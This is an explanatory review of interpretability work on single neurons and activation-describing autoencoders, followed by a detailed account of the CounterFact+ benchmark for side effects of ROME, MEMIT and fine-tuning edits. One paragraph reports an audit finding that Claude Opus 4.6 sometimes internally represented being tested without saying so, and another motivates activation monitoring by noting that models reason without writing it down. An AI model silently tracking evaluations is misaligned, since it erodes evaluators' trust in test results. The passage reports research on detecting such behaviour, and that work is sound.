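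*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) illustrates why explanations need testing on new text. It found rules describing 79% of randomly chosen sparse autoencoder units, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. The rules usually captured only the core of what a unit responded to. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) is closer to N2G in form. It represents each autoencoder feature as a graph of tokens that occur together, then clusters the graphs to find related features that would look unrelated in lists of top tokens. Foote and colleagues compared pairs of neurons for a similar purpose, but their graphs record which tokens the neuron needs, which co-occurrence alone doesn't establish.

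Several groups have returned to studying individual neurons. Many researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons mixed too many concepts to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and measured how much higher it scored the correct verb "are" than "is".

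To find the neurons responsible, they estimated each neuron's effect on that preference. They kept the neurons with the largest effects, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference remained. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of it, which made neurons as compact a basis as autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had required circuits about 100 times larger because they used each layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together.

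Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that performed steps in a chain of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state before naming the state's capital. Changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer. This is good evidence that neurons are worth studying, and it is causal evidence, which N2G's test doesn't provide. It doesn't validate the graphs, because the team chose neurons by their effect on the output, and a neuron can strongly affect an answer yet fire in contexts too varied for a trie to capture.

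Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, go further and call neurons "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". They work at the interpretability company Goodfire. They sort a neuron's activity into "modes" according to the circuits around it, and test written descriptions partly by using them to predict when the neuron fires. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of the early evidence for superposition, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the polysemantic neurons that Foote and colleagues tried to avoid by using a SoLU model may be less of an obstacle than they feared.

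In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons both by what makes them fire and by what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They could also steer the model's behavior about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap still used top-activating passages, the same kind of evidence N2G starts from, but combined them with automated descriptions and information about each neuron's effect.

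Another approach translates a model's activations on a particular token into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions suggested that the model sometimes internally represented that it was being tested without saying so. An N2G graph describes one neuron's behavior across many texts, whereas these descriptions cover the combined activity of many units on one token.

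Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have moved in this practical direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's outputs may catch fewer problems. This makes it more urgent to develop monitoring methods that inspect the model's activations.

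None of these projects from 2025 and 2026 reports a new test of N2G, so its accuracy on the neurons of a large current model seems to be unmeasured. Knowing that accuracy would be more useful now that interest in neurons has revived than it was when most researchers had moved on to autoencoder features.

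## CounterFact+: testing model edits for side effects

The model-editing team at the hackathon used ROME, a method that changes a model's weights, to make a model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then checked whether the edit had changed anything else. The edit worked, but the model now also completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". ROME had scored well on CounterFact, a benchmark that ROME's inventors had built partly to catch such side effects. CounterFact+ is a harder version of that benchmark.

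### Three ways to edit a fact

ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Louvre, "is located in" and Paris. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT models recall such facts. They found that the multilayer perceptron layers in the middle of the model matter most, when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. They treated one weight matrix in such a layer, *W*, as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key is a list of numbers representing the subject, and the value represents what the model has learned about that subject.

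To edit a fact, ROME first computes the subject's key *k*, averaging over short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value *v* that makes the model predict the new object but barely changes how the model completes "The Louvre is a". Finally, it changes the matrix:

new *W* = *W* + *u*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where *u* = (*v* − *Wk*) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. The matrix *C* summarizes the keys that the layer produces on Wikipedia text, and including its inverse limits the effect on those other keys. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

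The key represents the subject and not the question, so the new value enters the model's computation whenever "Louvre" appears in the text, even if the text has nothing to do with the museum's location.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It calculates the total change needed by the last of these layers, and each layer contributes a roughly equal share. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once.

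Constrained fine-tuning, or FT-L, is the simplest of the three methods. It continues ordinary training on the new fact, but updates only one layer and limits how much each weight can change.

### Loud facts

The hackathon team called the Obama error a "loud fact" because the edited fact affected unrelated sentences when the prompt mentioned the Louvre. Fine-tuning seemed to cause the same problem, though less often. The team named its proposed stricter measure "Specificity+".

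Their report also covers whether an edit changes the facts that logically follow from it. After an edit stating that Michelle Obama was married to Trump, the model didn't output that Trump was married to Michelle Obama. After an edit placing the Louvre in Rome, it didn't place the museum in Italy. Fine-tuning initially appeared to work for the Louvre example but not for the marriage.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues kept loud facts and the idea of a stricter measure, but left out the tests of logic. The ROME paper had already acknowledged that its edits work in only one direction, so the marriage result was less surprising. Loud facts were more damaging to ROME because they contradicted its reported specificity. Others have since run tests of logic. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether related facts change when they should, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering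 Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on questions that require combining facts.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues illustrated loud facts with GPT-2 Medium. After the Louvre edit, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the museum. Mentioning the museum also raised the model's scores for related words that were not in the edit, such as "Vatican".

### From CounterFact to CounterFact+

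CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements to which models assign low probability before editing. One changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. CounterFact checks specificity with ten neighborhood prompts about other people whose mother tongue is French, including Montesquieu and Léon Blum. The edited model should still assign "French" a higher probability than "English" for all of them.

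Testing on neighborhood prompts was already stricter than earlier practice. Meng and colleagues had found that testing on randomly chosen facts detected little damage, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects. But none of the neighborhood prompts mentions Darrieux, so they can't reveal an error that appears only when the prompt contains her name. The scoring also covers only two answers, "French" and "English", and not the rest of the vocabulary.

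CounterFact+ closes the first gap by stating the edit before each neighborhood prompt. In this example, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct completion is still "French". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the benchmark dynamic because the added sentence depends on the edit.

They scored the answers in three ways. In the formulas below, *P* is a probability before the edit and *P*\* is a probability after it. *c* is the correct answer, *e* is the edited answer, and *w* runs over every token in the vocabulary.

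- Neighborhood Score (NS) = the share of prompts for which *P*\*(*c*) > *P*\*(*e*)
- Neighborhood Magnitude (NM) = the average of *P*\*(*c*) − *P*\*(*e*)
- Neighborhood KL divergence (NKL) = the average of Σ *P*(*w*) ln(*P*(*w*) ÷ *P*\*(*w*))

NS and NM were part of the original CounterFact benchmark. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added NKL to close the second gap. NKL is zero if the edit leaves the model's next-token predictions unchanged, and it grows the more the edit changes them.

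In this invented example, a prompt given after the Louvre edit asks for the location of another museum in Paris. The probabilities change as follows, with "everything else" counted as one token for simplicity.

| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit | Contribution to NKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.243 |
| Rome | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Vatican | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.139 |

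"Paris" is still more likely than "Rome", so NS counts this prompt as a success. The difference between their probabilities falls from 0.5 to 0.3 but stays well above zero. Neither NS nor this difference shows that "Vatican" is now as likely as "Paris". NKL does reflect the change, with a divergence of about 0.24 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

### Results on three models

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested the editing methods on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J, making one edit at a time. These are the Neighborhood Scores:

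| Model | Editing method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | None | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| | FT-L | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| | ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| | FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-J | None | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| | FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Models edited with ROME or MEMIT score within four points of the unedited model on CounterFact, which makes the edits look almost harmless. On CounterFact+, however, GPT-J rates the wrong answer as more likely than the right one on about two-thirds of prompts after a ROME edit and on 60% after a MEMIT edit. MEMIT scores best on CounterFact wherever the team tested it, but FT-L scores best on CounterFact+ in all three models.

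The divergence results for GPT-J show the same pattern. From CounterFact to CounterFact+, NKL grows about 11-fold for MEMIT and fivefold for ROME, but only 1.6-fold for FT-L, which replaces MEMIT as the method with the lowest divergence. On GPT-2 XL, however, MEMIT has the lowest divergence on both sets of prompts, though its lead over FT-L on CounterFact+ is narrow.

The printed NKL values are useful only for such comparisons. For ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact+ prompts, the value is 0.000018, but the shift in NM on the same prompts implies an average divergence of at least 0.026 nats. The values may be this small because the team divided the sum by the number of tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000, which would leave the ratios unchanged.

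FT-L's better score doesn't make it the better editing method. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, its edits carried over to reworded versions of the fact only 48% of the time, compared with 99% for ROME. A fact the model has learned in only one wording has fewer chances to affect unrelated answers, and a method that changed nothing would have perfect specificity.

### Copying from the prompt

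Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts. When the edit is stated just before the question and ends with "English", that word may become more likely even in an unedited model. A low score could therefore reflect copying as well as damage to the weights.

The unedited model serves as a control. On GPT-J, its score falls by 20 points when the extra sentence appears, compared with 46 points after a ROME edit, 42 after MEMIT and 25 after FT-L. Subtracting the 20 points gives a rough estimate of each edit's contribution: 26 points for ROME, 22 for MEMIT and 5 for FT-L. The estimate is rough because NS records only which answer is more probable, so small effects from the edit and the prompt could together reverse an answer that neither would reverse alone.

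NM gives stronger evidence. In the unedited GPT-J, the extra sentence raises the correct answer's average lead from 0.07 to 0.11, even though more individual answers are wrong. After a ROME edit, the same sentence lowers the lead from 0.05 to −0.12. NKL also helps because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, so it doesn't count the prompt's effect on an unedited model as damage from the edit.

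Editing might still make a model more likely to copy, which would itself be a side effect. Users would encounter it, since people discussing an edited fact will often state that fact. Placing the same false claim about an unedited person before the question could separate this effect from ordinary copying, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues didn't run that control.

The hackathon's Obama example avoids the problem because "Louvre is cool" doesn't contain the word "Rome", but it is only one example. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, ran a similar test on a large scale. They edited facts about a subject and then asked about something else, such as the Eiffel Tower's color after an edit moved it to New York. The unedited GPT-J preferred the true answer to the edited one 80% of the time, which fell to 12% after ROME edits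 and 26% after MEMIT edits. The prompts didn't contain the edited answer, so the models can't have copied it, which makes this the best evidence that loud facts come from the edit.

A known flaw in ROME's code probably doesn't explain its weakness on CounterFact+. *Rebuilding ROME* found that some edits make a model collapse and traced this to the original implementation. But a collapsed model should also fail on ordinary CounterFact prompts, where ROME does well. MEMIT also has the same weakness on CounterFact+.

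### Why edited facts intrude

Wang and colleagues also used CounterFact+ prompts, which they called "Distract Neighborhood", on 1,683 facts from CounterFact and another dataset. In their tests, GPT-J scored 62% with no edit, 30% after ROME and 38% after MEMIT, all within three points of the original results.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the model's attention heads. When an edited model is about to answer, some heads focus too heavily on the edited subject. They tested this by restoring the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. On the CounterFact+ prompts, this raised the probability of the correct answer by 29% and cut that of the edited answer by 54%.

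During editing, their remedy penalizes any attention head that attends to the subject more than the strongest head in the same layer did before the edit. With this penalty, ROME's score on GPT-J rose from 30% to 49%, still short of the unedited model's 62%. Success on reworded versions of the edited fact fell only from 99.6% to 96.4%.

Greater size alone doesn't prevent loud facts, at least in the range these tests covered. Specificity improved with size in Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' three models, but so did the unedited models' scores, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ROME scored 52% on Llama 3 8B but only 9% on the larger GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. The unedited models scored 64% and 58%, respectively. Neither team tested a model close in size to today's largest.

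### Later tests of specificity

CounterFact+ hasn't replaced CounterFact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026) still described the older comparison of two answers as the standard protocol. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) also uses the name "CounterFact+", but for a different dataset, in which a high score means that an edit carried over to reworded questions as intended.

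Other researchers have broadened the search for side effects. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) cites Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues and argues that the usual specificity tests are too narrow to catch all the damage. *FisherEdit* (2026) makes many edits in sequence and then checks the model's general abilities on five other benchmarks. This addresses one limit that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledged, which is that they hadn't tested simultaneous edits. They also hadn't tested dialogue, and they noted that finding failures by reading outputs takes too much work to scale.

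Some newer work measures changes in probability, as NKL does. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits a model's moral judgments, found that a standard specificity metric gave every comparison the same score, which hid real differences between methods. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on random text.

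Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct criticism in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They object to tests that compare an edited model with a fixed correct answer instead of with the model's own behavior before the edit. On CounterFact, the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the dataset's answer on only 51% of the specificity questions they sampled. On the other 49%, it still passed the two-answer comparison 81% of the time. Models could therefore pass the test for preserving knowledge that they didn't have.

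The comparison was also insensitive. Liu and colleagues varied how strongly MEMIT protected existing knowledge, by a factor of 10,000. From the strongest protection to the weakest, the two-answer score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552. With the weakest protection, the model's most likely next token changed on about a quarter of the questions. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how many of the model's top predictions survive an edit, which is easier to interpret than KL divergence.

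Their criticism applies to NS on CounterFact+, which uses the same comparison. The harder prompts reduce the insensitivity. On GPT-J, the three editing methods score within 3 points of one another on CounterFact, but their scores span 21 points on CounterFact+. The harder prompts don't solve the problem of fixed answers, though. The unedited GPT-J already prefers the wrong answer on 37% of CounterFact+ prompts, so a score of 0.54 is hard to interpret without that baseline.

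The criticism largely doesn't apply to NKL. Liu and colleagues use a nearly identical calculation as their baseline and don't claim to have invented it, though they don't cite the CounterFact+ paper. NKL shares two weaknesses with their measures. It measures changes only in the next-token prediction, so it misses changes later in an answer, and it counts a harmless change of wording as damage.

Liu and colleagues' tests would also miss many loud facts, because their specificity questions don't mention the edited fact first. Liu and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts at once, while Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues inserted one. A test would cover more of the likely damage than either team's did if it combined large batches of edits, prompts that mention an edited subject, and a comparison of full probability distributions.
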